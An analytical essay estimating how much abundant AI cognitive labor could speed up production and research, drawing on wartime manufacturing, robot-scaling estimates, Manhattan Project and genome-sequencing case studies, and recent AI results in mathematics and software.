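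Some of this speed came from doing much of the construction away from the ways, the berths where a ship is assembled before launch. Workers welded large sections elsewhere and joined them on the ways, which freed each berth sooner. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, describes how 16 yards delivered 2,699 ships this way. In November 1942 one yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, but it had prepared the sections beforehand.

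Historical records also weaken the idea that practice alone explains the gains. In Thompson's 1997 draft, output per worker at Calship, a large shipyard in Los Angeles, rose along with equipment per worker. It also rose as quality fell, measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Some Liberty ships cracked at sea, and a few broke in two. The published version, Thompson (2001), finds that estimates of how fast the builders learned depend heavily on whether they include the new data on equipment.

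More thinking would help differently with each of these causes. Better engineers might find better methods sooner, but cranes and welding machines take money and time to install. Some of the savings came from weaker hulls, which nobody would want to copy, although better knowledge of how welded steel behaves in the cold might have allowed fast construction without the cracks.

The gains at the shipyards came alongside losses elsewhere. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, or about 19 percent in all. Factories were suddenly changing products and hiring inexperienced workers.

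Still, some improvements were available to anyone who looked hard enough. When orders surged during the war, productivity rose most in plants that were already using their workers and machines intensively. Their managers could not just hire more people or run idle machines, so they had to find better methods. Managers elsewhere may have missed similar improvements because nothing forced them to look.

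A modern car plant shows how such improvements can spread. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson followed a plant as it began making new models. Average defects per car fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks. A second shift started after seven weeks, having trained by watching the first for a week, and did not begin with a high defect rate. The plant's learning was therefore mostly in its equipment and procedures, which newcomers could use right away. An AI system could pass such lessons on to other plants even faster, but each plant would first need the same equipment.

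### How fast robot production could grow

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how factories would respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They compared cases in which a war abruptly raised demand for a complex product. A multiplier of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before the shock | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
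|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes synthetic rubber and drones, so the full record is more varied than the range suggests. If the range held for four-legged robots, whose output already doubles every 10 months, their output would double every five to eight months.

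A new robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, though it can take as little as six to nine. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an old plant there is faster, and Ford switched a large plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

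The difference between China and the West shows that most of the two years is not physically necessary, since concrete and machine tools behave the same way in both places. But better planning alone would not remove all of the difference, because some of it comes from permits and from how close suppliers are to one another, which a better plan would not change.

Most robot parts are already in good supply. The exception is the precision reducer, a gearbox that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation at the joint. A basic humanoid needs about six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, among others. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if humanoid makers bought them all. That is about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids that companies made in 2025. Designs with very dexterous hands could need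 three times as many reducers.

If demand surged at the end of 2027, extending the historical growth rates would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière give lower figures because of limits on factories and reducers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

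These estimates assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. So the study does not test the effect of abundant cognitive labor. Smarter designers might need fewer reducers. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers because its software was good enough. Better managers might also install and adjust a production line faster.

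### Converting car factories in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, and its appendices explicitly use the Second World War as the model. During the war, countries converted car plants to make planes and tanks and redirected materials and transport to match. In the scenario, superintelligent AI manages a similar conversion to robot production, "about 5x faster". In one of the two endings, the company OpenBrain starts to convert a tenth of American car factories in February 2028, which might yield 100,000 robots a month, and production is projected to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. In the other, production reaches a million a month by the end of the year.

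A million a month is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière find plausible for humanoids by the end of 2030, although the scenario also counts vehicles and assembly equipment. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan offers a wartime comparison. Ford broke ground in April 1941, finished its first bomber in September 1942 and reached one an hour in 1944, about three years after it started. At five times the speed, that would take about seven months, and Ford's conversion of the Louisville plant would take two months.

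Kokotajlo and colleagues call the fivefold figure a guess. They cite a report that Elon Musk built a large data center, Colossus, in about a tenth of the usual time, but discount it heavily. Berg and Ho's figures imply that it took about a quarter of the usual time. But a data center is largely a building full of purchased equipment, while a robot factory needs machine tools and gearboxes whose makers would also have to expand.

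Wartime conditions were also unusually favorable for converting factories. According to Rockoff, American car makers were used to tearing out production lines for each new model, and plants already in operation had managers and workers in place. By about 1943 the country was making more aircraft than it had pilots to fly, so officials cut production.

### Robots that build robots

Factories could grow much faster if they produced their own workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of such growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

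At first, AI directs human workers. It watches each task through cameras and microphones, gives advice, and plans whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that advice could make the average worker about twice as productive, near the level of the best workers in a firm. Better organization could triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Office workers who move to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

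Multiplying these gains gives a generous estimate. Top firms are productive partly because they have better workers and machines, so the estimate may count some of the same advantage twice, and AI advice cannot supply the machines. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so only some countries could double their manual workforce, and the new workers would need tools and materials. If AI delivered only half of each improvement, output would rise 4.5-fold. Wartime manufacturing gained many new workers and its productivity fell for several years, but it had no AI to train them.

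When robots can do all physical work, including making more robots, their number can grow exponentially. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a fully automated industry could double its robots in about a year. They calculate that American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half of its physical capital, could replace that capital in about two years. AI management might cut this to a year or less.

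The other calculation starts from a $100,000 robot that works day and night and does twice as much per hour as an average worker. It does the work of six people who earn $40,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of its factory, which owners normally spread over about ten years. A fast-growing industry would have to build new factories much sooner. Allowing for that raises the doubling time to one or two years, and cheaper AI thinking lowers it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this calculation less. Their appendix ends by putting the first doublings at "a few years", so one year is the optimistic end of their range.

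They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the stock of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The table starts from a doubling time of one year and shows how long a thousandfold increase would take.

| Doublings of the stock before its growth rate doubles | Years to a thousandfold increase |
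|---|---|
| Growth rate never rises | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 2 |

They suggest that robots could eventually double in days or weeks, because living things do. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Something with a brain can therefore copy itself that quickly, but these animals eat food that other organisms make. An automated industry would have to produce its own steel, chips and electricity. If the stock must double three times for each doubling of the growth rate, doubling times would fall below two weeks only after it had grown about 30,000-fold.

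Energy may limit how fast some routes to mass production can scale up. If a solar panel takes a year to return the energy used to make it, an industry that ran only on such panels could not double faster than about every eight months. Better panels or another source of power would allow faster doubling.

### An estimate from American industry data

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast output could grow. Input-output analysis of these tables shows how much steel, electricity and machining an economy needs to make more of everything, including the machines themselves. If robots and AI did all the work and owners reinvested everything, output could double about every year with 2017 production methods. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change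 this, because they are a small share of the total.

An invented economy shows how much reinvestment affects growth. Each machine makes 1.1 new machines a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out. If the owners keep every new machine for production, the stock doubles in a year. If people consume four-fifths of the output, roughly the share they consume now, the stock grows by 12 percent a year and takes about six years to double. If half of the output is reinvested, doubling takes a little under two years, close to Binder's figure of 20 months. Today's economy doesn't reinvest more because there would be nobody to run the extra machines, a limit that automation would remove.

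Construction times slow growth more than the headline suggests. If a year's investment would double the stock but every new factory took two years to open, the stock would double every two years. If factories opened in nine months, as in the fastest Chinese cases, it would double about every 17 months. Binder also finds that the doubling time stays well under two years despite construction delays, but only if builders work faster than most Western ones do now.

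The economy would also need time to change what it makes. American factories now produce mostly consumer goods and have few of the machine tools needed for a rapid build-out. Suppose an automated sector could double every year, and the rest of the economy fed it a fraction s of its output. The new sector would match the old economy after log₂(1 + 1/s) years, which is 3.5 years if s is a tenth, 6.7 if it is a hundredth and 10 if it is a thousandth. Binder's more detailed model gives similar times. In that model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

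Binder's estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes no new technology and existing methods suit human workers. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive ore would make little difference.

The riskiest assumption is that machines can do every necessary task. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This considerably weakens the objection about weak links, but only if the freed workers can do the remaining task. They couldn't if it required years of training or a government license.

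### Whether AI learns more from each unit

Estimates of rapid growth rely on costs falling as output accumulates. AI might also learn more from each robot or ship. If it learned ten times as much per unit as people do, then on Wright's curve its costs would equal those people would reach after making ten times as many units, a little less than half of people's costs at the same output. Its costs would still fall by the same 20 percent with each doubling of output, so the advantage would be large but would not grow.

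Alternatively, AI might follow a steeper curve. If costs fell 30 percent with each doubling, then after ten doublings they would be about a quarter of those on the ordinary curve. A better theory can replace the experience of building many units. Medieval builders learned how much a vault could bear partly by watching vaults collapse, while an engineer who knows mechanics can calculate it. The gap between the curves widens if the less able builders stop improving altogether. No data exist on AI systems that run whole factories, so choosing between the two curves is a guess.

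Experience may also explain less of the improvement than the curves suggest. American military production is an unusual test of this, because the war rather than falling prices determined how much factories made. About half of the fall in costs was associated with growing experience, and the other half with the passage of time. A company that fit ten years of output into one would get all of the gains from experience but only about a tenth of the gains that came with time. AI could also speed up some of the gains that came with time if they came from research elsewhere, but not if they came from waiting for new machines to arrive.

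## Faster routes that were missed or found late

Later inventions allow a partial test of what a million extra engineers might have achieved in a crash program. For whatever held a program up, we can look for a better route that someone discovered afterwards. If the materials and tools of the time would have allowed that route, the delay was partly due to nobody having thought of it. If the route needed an alloy, a machine or a measurement that did not yet exist, more thinking alone would not have been enough.

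The test overstates how much time better thinking could have saved, because we now know which idea worked. Suppose engineers in 1942 could see 20 plausible ways to fix a machine, and each took two months to build and try. Someone who already knew the answer would need two months. Engineers who tried the fixes one at a time in random order would need 21 months on average. Better theory might cut the list to four fixes and the average to five months, but the engineers might still have to find the right one by trying them. The test also has a smaller bias the other way, because it leaves out faster routes that nobody has found yet.

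A better technique also has to be applied, so it saves calendar time only if applying it takes less time than the wait it replaces. In a breakdown of what the atomic bomb required, Ord (2022) divides each method of separating uranium into a technique, which someone had to work out, and the work of applying it.

### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder, so that the heavier U-238 molecules drift toward the wall and the lighter U-235 molecules collect nearer the middle. In 1941 many American scientists thought it was the best way to enrich uranium. The centrifuge received nearly four times as much money that year as gaseous diffusion, the method later used at Oak Ridge's K-25 plant (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). Most of the research depended on one physicist, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, while Westinghouse worked on an industrial version.

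The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, part of its web history of the project, explains why officials gave up on the centrifuge. At certain speeds the machines vibrated so badly that they might shake apart. Motors, shafts and bearings kept failing, and Westinghouse could not make a seal that held the corrosive gas. Beams's test machine separated only 60 percent as much as theory predicted. The chemist Harold Urey had estimated that 6,000 centrifuges could make 100 grams of U-235 a day, but by the fall of 1942 the estimate had risen to as many as 25,000. On 12 November a committee chose gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic method for full-scale plants and left the centrifuge with a small research budget.

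The machines then improved. In *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, a talk based on Army records, Reed says that engineers ran a full-scale prototype at close to production speed and pilot units came close to the enrichment that theory predicted. But he cites a December 1943 estimate that a plant of 30,000 machines would not reach 0.4 kilograms a day until December 1945. General Groves ended the work in January 1944. If that estimate was accurate, he was right, because Oak Ridge finished shipping Little Boy's uranium in July 1945.

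In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, Max Steenbeck and others, working as prisoners in the Soviet Union, solved the mechanical problems by changing how the rotor was supported, how it settled as it spun and how it was driven. According to Wellerstein, the researcher R. Scott Kemp argues that these fixes relied on engineering mostly invented around 1900, and that Beams's design failed because nobody developed it fully. The fixes needed no special materials. *A separation process economical in energy, but proliferating*, from the French educational site La Radioactivité, credits later progress to carbon fiber, which arrived in the late 1980s. That must refer to faster machines, since the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* dates the first commercial centrifuge plants to the 1960s. So 1940s materials were probably good enough for a working centrifuge, though not for the best modern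 ones.

Every enrichment plant now operating uses centrifuges, mainly because they need so little power. The World Nuclear Association estimates that gaseous diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work and modern centrifuges about 50. At those rates, enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes about 7 million kilowatt-hours by centrifuge and 350 million by diffusion, which is roughly 4 percent of what the reactor generates. But this fifty-fold saving would not have produced the first bomb any sooner, because electricity supply was not holding up the work at Oak Ridge.

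The time that could have been saved depends on how fast Westinghouse could have built the machines. It had offered 1,000 a month, starting six months after an order. If the government had ordered them on 12 November 1942 and each had started work on delivery, their total output would have grown with the square of the time since deliveries began.

| Performance of the machines | Output per machine (grams a day) | Little Boy's 64 kilograms complete |
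|---|---|---|
| As Urey first expected | 1/60 | September 1944 |
| As the 1942 tests suggested | 1/250 | January 1946 |
| Actual date, with Oak Ridge's other methods | | July 1945 |

A good centrifuge design in 1942 might therefore have delivered the uranium about ten months sooner. That estimate is generous because it omits installation, breakdowns and the time a chain of centrifuges needs to fill with gas. Los Alamos did not freeze the gun design until February 1945, so the bomb would have been ready only about five months sooner unless its designers had worked faster. The bottleneck would have moved from enrichment to centrifuge manufacture, and then to weapon design.

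It is harder to say whether anyone could have found the good design by 1942. Zippe's group spent several years building and testing machines. Better theory could have predicted much of the vibration, but engineers had to test bearings and seals in practice. Wellerstein also points out that the Manhattan Project backed several methods at once but usually assigned each to a single laboratory, so if its leader chose the wrong approach, nobody else was likely to find the right one. Abundant cognitive labor could easily correct that sort of failure by giving each method many independent teams.

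The United States later had plenty of talent in the field. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) reports that American centrifuges led the world in performance for much of the 25 years after the government revived the program, but that the country never managed to commercialize them.

### Bomb cores that needed less material

On 19 July 1945, three days after the Trinity test, Oppenheimer suggested putting Little Boy's uranium into the cores of several of the more efficient implosion bombs instead. Groves refused because the change would have delayed the first attack.

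In April and May 1948, at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific, Los Alamos tested new bomb cores that got more out of the same uranium and plutonium. Partly because of these cores, the American stockpile grew from about 50 bombs in the middle of that year to about 170 a year later. Wartime scientists already had some of the ideas, but they lacked evidence that the cores would work.

A more efficient core would have saved almost no time on the first uranium bomb. Halving the uranium it needed would have made enough material available by late March 1945, but that required an implosion design, which nobody would have trusted before the Trinity test in July. By then, the rest of Little Boy's uranium had arrived anyway. After July, a more efficient core would have allowed more bombs.

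### German graphite

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The Americans used graphite. The Germans chose heavy water, which was scarce, and never got a reactor to run. The usual explanation for their choice is that the physicist Walther Bothe made an error when he measured graphite in January 1941. After the war Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German program, blamed the error on air between Bothe's graphite blocks.

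Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this story after redoing the calculations with modern data. Heisenberg had predicted a neutron absorption of 3 millibarns for pure carbon, which was nearly right. Bothe measured 9.2 for the best graphite that Siemens made, and attributed 7.5 of it to the carbon itself. A colleague calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8.

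Bothe made two mistakes, and the Americans made or nearly made both. Like Enrico Fermi, he used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated his result by about a fifth. He also burned some graphite to measure how many neutrons the impurities in the ash absorbed, without knowing that burning drives off boron, a very strong absorber. Fermi ran the same experiment that month and found less than half the absorption he expected. His colleague Leo Szilard guessed that the boron was escaping, but the manufacturer's physicist dismissed the idea for much the same reason that Bothe did.

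By April 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found the boron in the Siemens graphite. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. Park and colleagues calculate that Bothe could have arrived at 5.0 for carbon, compared with the Manhattan Project's 4.9, if he had used Hanle's result and a better scattering value, which he did use in 1944. More thinking and better communication could therefore have corrected the German physics within months.

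Getting the physics right would not have produced a German graphite reactor, because Germany lacked suitable raw material. With modern values, the Siemens graphite has a neutron absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the graphite that the Americans ended up with. Park and colleagues conclude that a reactor built with the Siemens graphite would have been impractically large. The graphite contained boron from the coke that Siemens used to make it. Imports of purer American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, steelmakers were short of coke of any kind, and nobody invented a process to remove the boron until 1947.

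Better thinking could have helped the Americans more. Szilard started asking companies for pure graphite in July 1939. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited Speer, a small Pennsylvania firm that was trying to make more conductive electrodes, and learned that coke from a nearby refinery contained unusually little boron. By May 1942, a test pile made with Speer's graphite had almost sustained a chain reaction.

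Someone who knew how much boron mattered could have surveyed the country's cokes in 1940 and perhaps saved a year or more. The project would then have had to wait for tons of graphite and for pure uranium, which American plants did not begin making in quantity until 1942. Even with the highest wartime priority, the graphite for the first reactor took until 2 December 1942.

### The idea behind the hydrogen bomb

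The hydrogen bomb is the clearest case of a program that lacked an idea. Edward Teller had been working since 1942 on a design called the Super, and a conference at Los Alamos in 1946 judged that it would probably work. In 1950, after President Truman ordered an all-out effort, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues checked the design with long hand calculations, which John von Neumann's group repeated on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The calculations showed that the Super would need far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed, and would probably fail even then. Reactors could make tritium only by making less plutonium.

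On 9 March 1951 Ulam and Teller set out a different concept in a secret report. Hans Bethe later wrote that it surprised him about as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists in 1939. But its ingredients were old, and in 1946 von Neumann and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had recorded an invention that contained part of it. The new concept also needed much less tritium than the old one. By the hindsight test, a better team could have found it about five years earlier.

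Other countries later found the same concept, so we can compare how long they searched with how long they took to build. The dates of the ideas are approximate because some come from participants' memories.

| Country | First fission test | Workable idea | First test of the idea | Months of search | Months from idea to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | March 1951 | November 1952 | 68 | 20 |
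| Soviet Union | August 1949 | Spring 1954 | November 1955 | About 55 | About 19 |
| France | February 1960 | April 1967 | August 1968 | 86 | 16 |
| China | October 1964 | Autumn 1965 | December 1966 | About 12 | About 14 |

The search for the idea took one to seven years. The time from idea to test varied much less, although the four countries differed enormously in wealth and industry. If each had had the idea on the day of its first fission test, the interval between that test and the later one would have been two to six times shorter.

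That overstates the value of the idea alone. The American effort was small between 1946 and 1950, France gave the work little priority for years, and every country after the first knew that it could be done. The remaining 14 to 20 months also included much calculation, which faster thinkers would have shortened. But people still had to build the device, make its fuel and prepare a test site, and these steps became the constraint as soon as the idea arrived.

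### The cavity magnetron

Radar finds objects by bouncing radio waves off them. With shorter waves, an aerial small enough to fit in an aircraft can produce a narrower beam, but in 1939 British and American engineers had no strong source of waves about 10 centimeters long. On 21 February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, at the University of Birmingham, switched on a cavity magnetron, in which electrons circle past hollows cut in a copper block and produce powerful radio waves. It gave about 400 watts, and by the summer engineers in British industry had raised that to around 10 kilowatts.

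The magnetron easily passes the hindsight test, since it needed only copper, a magnet and a vacuum pump. The German engineer Hans Hollmann applied for a patent on a similar device in 1935, but the German military preferred a tube with a steadier frequency. In 1936 and 1937, engineers in Leningrad built one that produced 300 watts at 9 centimeters, but they didn't publish it until 1940. The idea was available about three years before Randall and Boot built theirs, but nobody who had it also had a pressing need for short-wave radar and the money to develop it.

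A British mission took a magnetron to the United States in September 1940, and the MIT Radiation Laboratory opened that November to build radar around it. Bell Telephone Laboratories was making copies within weeks. The rest of the radar set took longer. British bombers first used 10-centimeter radar over Germany in January 1943, and patrol aircraft were hunting submarines with it by March, about three years after the first magnetron ran. A radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns passed Army trials in early 1942 but did not reach combat until early 1944.

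During those years engineers developed receivers and ways to protect them from the radar set's own pulses, factories learned to make the sets, and the services trained people to use them. If someone had recognized the value of the Leningrad device in 1937, short-wave radar could in principle have arrived up to three years sooner. In peacetime, though, the next obstacle would probably have been getting a government to pay for a Radiation Laboratory.

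### Shotgun sequencing and Celera

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, set out in 1990 to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. No machine can read a whole chromosome from end to end, so in shotgun sequencing researchers break DNA into random overlapping fragments, read a few hundred letters from each, and use a computer to fit the pieces together. From 1982 until 1995 the largest genome completed this way was a virus with 48,502 letters. Sequencing machines improved during that time, but according to *Microbial genome sequencing* nobody had software that could assemble enough random pieces. In 1995 a team that included Craig Venter assembled the 1.8 million letters of a bacterium. For much of those 13 years the field lacked a computing method, although faster computers also helped make the 1995 result possible.

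Human DNA is harder because it is full of repeated passages, so many fragments seem to fit in more than one place. The public project therefore cut the genome into overlapping pieces of about 170,000 letters, worked out where each one belonged, and used the shotgun method on each piece. In May 1998 Venter's new company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would skip the map and shotgun the entire genome at once, in three years, for about $300 million. The public project had a budget of about $3 billion.

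The price comparison overstates Celera's advantage. The public project's $3 billion covered 15 years of maps, machines and other research, while its working draft cost about $300 million worldwide, as Pihl-Carey reported when the draft came out in June 2000. Waterston, Lander and Sulston put the mapping and preparation that Celera hoped to avoid at only about 10 percent of the cost of sequencing in *On the sequencing of the human genome*. Both sides also used new machines that ran around the clock, so the method was not the only change.

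Eric Lander, one of the leaders of the public project, told The New York Times in 2001 that Celera's method "was a flop". In 2002 he and two other leaders, Waterston and Sulston, argued that Celera had not tested the method at all. Venter had planned to read each letter of the genome ten times on average, but Celera read it about five times and made up the difference with public data. It cut the public sequence into 550-letter pieces, each overlapping the next by exactly half. In a simulation on one chromosome, the original could be rebuilt almost completely from such evenly spaced pieces, with half the sequence in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random reads, the equivalent figure was only 11,000 letters, even at two and a half times the coverage.

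In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues at Celera replied that the simulated chromosome was about 1 percent of the genome and unusually well finished. When they cut up all the public data and allowed for its errors, the pieces could not be put back together, and only half the sequence lay in stretches of 6,800 letters or more. They credited the long-range order of the published genome to Celera's 27 million reads, taken in pairs from opposite ends of the same fragments.

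Waterston and colleagues were right on the narrow point that Celera published no assembly from its own data alone, and Myers and colleagues accepted that neither of their assemblies was a completely pure use of whole-genome shotgun. So the episode can't show how well the method would have worked by itself on human DNA in 2000. Its later record is better. Waterston and colleagues expected it to be useful for drafts, and according to *Harvesting the Mouse Genome*, one large center found that combining it with the older approach roughly halved the reads needed to finish a stretch of mouse DNA.

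Celera and the public project announced their drafts together in June 2000, about two years after Celera launched. The public project had brought its deadlines forward after Celera appeared, but yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* notes that people still disagree about whether the competition sped it up. Venter's method and the rivalry may each have saved a year or so on the draft.

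Closing the gaps then became the slow step. Waterston told Genome Biology (2004) that a laboratory had already spent two or three years trying to finish the fruit fly genome after Celera's shotgun draft. The public project announced a finished human sequence in April 2003, nearly three years after its draft. About 8 percent of the genome stayed unread until 2022, when newer machines could read much longer stretches of DNA.

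The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, present it as a model of intelligent people noticing and removing bottlenecks. But taking 12 and a half years instead of 15 is a speed-up of only 1.2 times, and part of that gain came from better machines, which engineers had to invent and build.

### Whether better design removes waits or moves them

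A better idea often saved a year or more, though the next step then usually held up the work. Finding the idea could take a year or a decade. The steps that followed were more predictable. They took 14 to 20 months for the hydrogen bombs and about three years for both short-wave radar and closing the gaps in the genome. A better idea would have saved no time where raw material was the limit, as with German graphite.

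This suggests that superhuman design would help programs that are stuck for lack of an idea much more than those that already have one. A designer with vastly more cognitive labor would also work on the next constraint. Suppose a program spends 60 months searching for an idea and 18 months building and testing it. Having the idea at once would make the program 4.3 times as fast. Also halving the time for building and testing would save only nine more months, but it would make the program 8.7 times as fast.

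To get that second improvement, designers have to choose a route partly for how quickly people can build and test it. A skilled workshop could copy the magnetron, whereas even a sound design for the wartime centrifuge would have needed thousands of precise machines. With abundant cognitive labor, a program could compare hundreds of routes for speed of building and testing before anyone ordered parts, which no wartime staff had time to do. The comparison would still depend on estimates of how new machines would behave, and Urey's estimate for the 100-gram plant was wrong by a factor of four.

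## What AI has sped up in research so far

No wartime program had cheap and plentiful cognitive labor, but mathematicians and programmers now have something close to it. AI systems write proofs and code much faster than people do, so researchers can measure pass-through, the share of a speed-up in one stage of research that carries through to finished results.

Suppose a research group writes 10 papers a month, and its reviewers can check up to 12. If AI raises the number of drafts to 30, the group writes 200 percent more but finishes 12 papers, only 20 percent more than before. Pass-through, the percentage increase in finished papers divided by the percentage increase in drafts, is 10 percent. If AI raises the number of drafts to 90, the group still finishes 12 papers, and pass-through falls to 2.5 percent.

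At the start the reviewers had time to spare, so checking limited the group's output only once drafts became plentiful. Doubling the reviewers' capacity to 24 papers would then double that output. Little of the increase in drafts carried through to output, but that doesn't show whether the reviewers can't work faster or whether nobody has yet tried to help them.

### Mathematics

Mathematics needs few physical inputs besides computers, so AI should help it sooner than most sciences. Some early claims of AI progress in the field were wrong. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published work he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.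 The literature search was useful, but GPT-5 had not proved anything new.

Ten months later OpenAI had much better evidence when it published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each unsolved for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that a computer had verified every step of all ten proofs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, AI generated the arguments, and the company's staff helped write them up and translate them into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

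The next large release, on 6 October 2026, was much harder to check. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, or about one family for every 11 problems. Each selected result used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). At that rate, the 372 families would have used about 1,100 hours' worth, not counting the failed attempts.

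Only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2 percent of the 722 papers, but the true share with errors could be much higher, since outside mathematicians had barely started reading them.

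A Lean check establishes that the steps of a proof follow from one another. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and that the result is new and worth having. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the papers, but that the group has not endorsed the findings.

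If an expert needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, checking the whole collection would take about 29,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of full-time work. Many experts could share that work, but few people are qualified to judge any one result. Some of the papers are also hard to read, and a proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians little to build on, even if it is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found a solution to one of his favorite problems in the collection and could not make sense of it.

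Unlike running a clinical trial, checking a proof is almost entirely cognitive labor, so AI can speed that up too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It said the model found the solution in 88 hours, and that translating it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verifying it took another 17. If such translation becomes routine, mathematicians could spend their time working out what results mean instead of checking whether they are correct.

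It is harder to say how much human work those 88 hours replaced. According to Information Age, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies this. There is similar uncertainty about the October results, which OpenAI says came mostly from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

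### Software

Software gives better measurements than mathematics because programmers' tools record each stage of their work. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, then submits one or more commits as a pull request for colleagues to review before the changes become part of the program. When enough changes are ready, the team publishes a new version, called a release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents write and edit code while a person watches, and autonomous agents complete a whole task alone. The table gives the estimated increase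 in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

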